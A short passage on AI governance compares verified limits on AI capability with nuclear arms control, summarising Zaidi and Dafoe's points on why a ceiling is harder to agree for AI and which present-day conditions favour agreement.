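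The parallel with nuclear weapons is weakest for a verified limit on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once enough of them would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Moscow and Washington could therefore each accept a ceiling without fearing that the other would gain much from slight cheating. AI has no obvious point at which more capability stops being useful, so a government that believes it is in a race has more to fear from a ceiling.

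Governments also controlled early nuclear technology, whereas private companies develop most AI and expect to profit from it. Leaders in 1946 had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, but the worst dangers of AI remain largely theoretical. Some differences favour agreement today. Zaidi and Dafoe think that the great powers now know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1940s, and that their economic systems make their interests less directly opposed.
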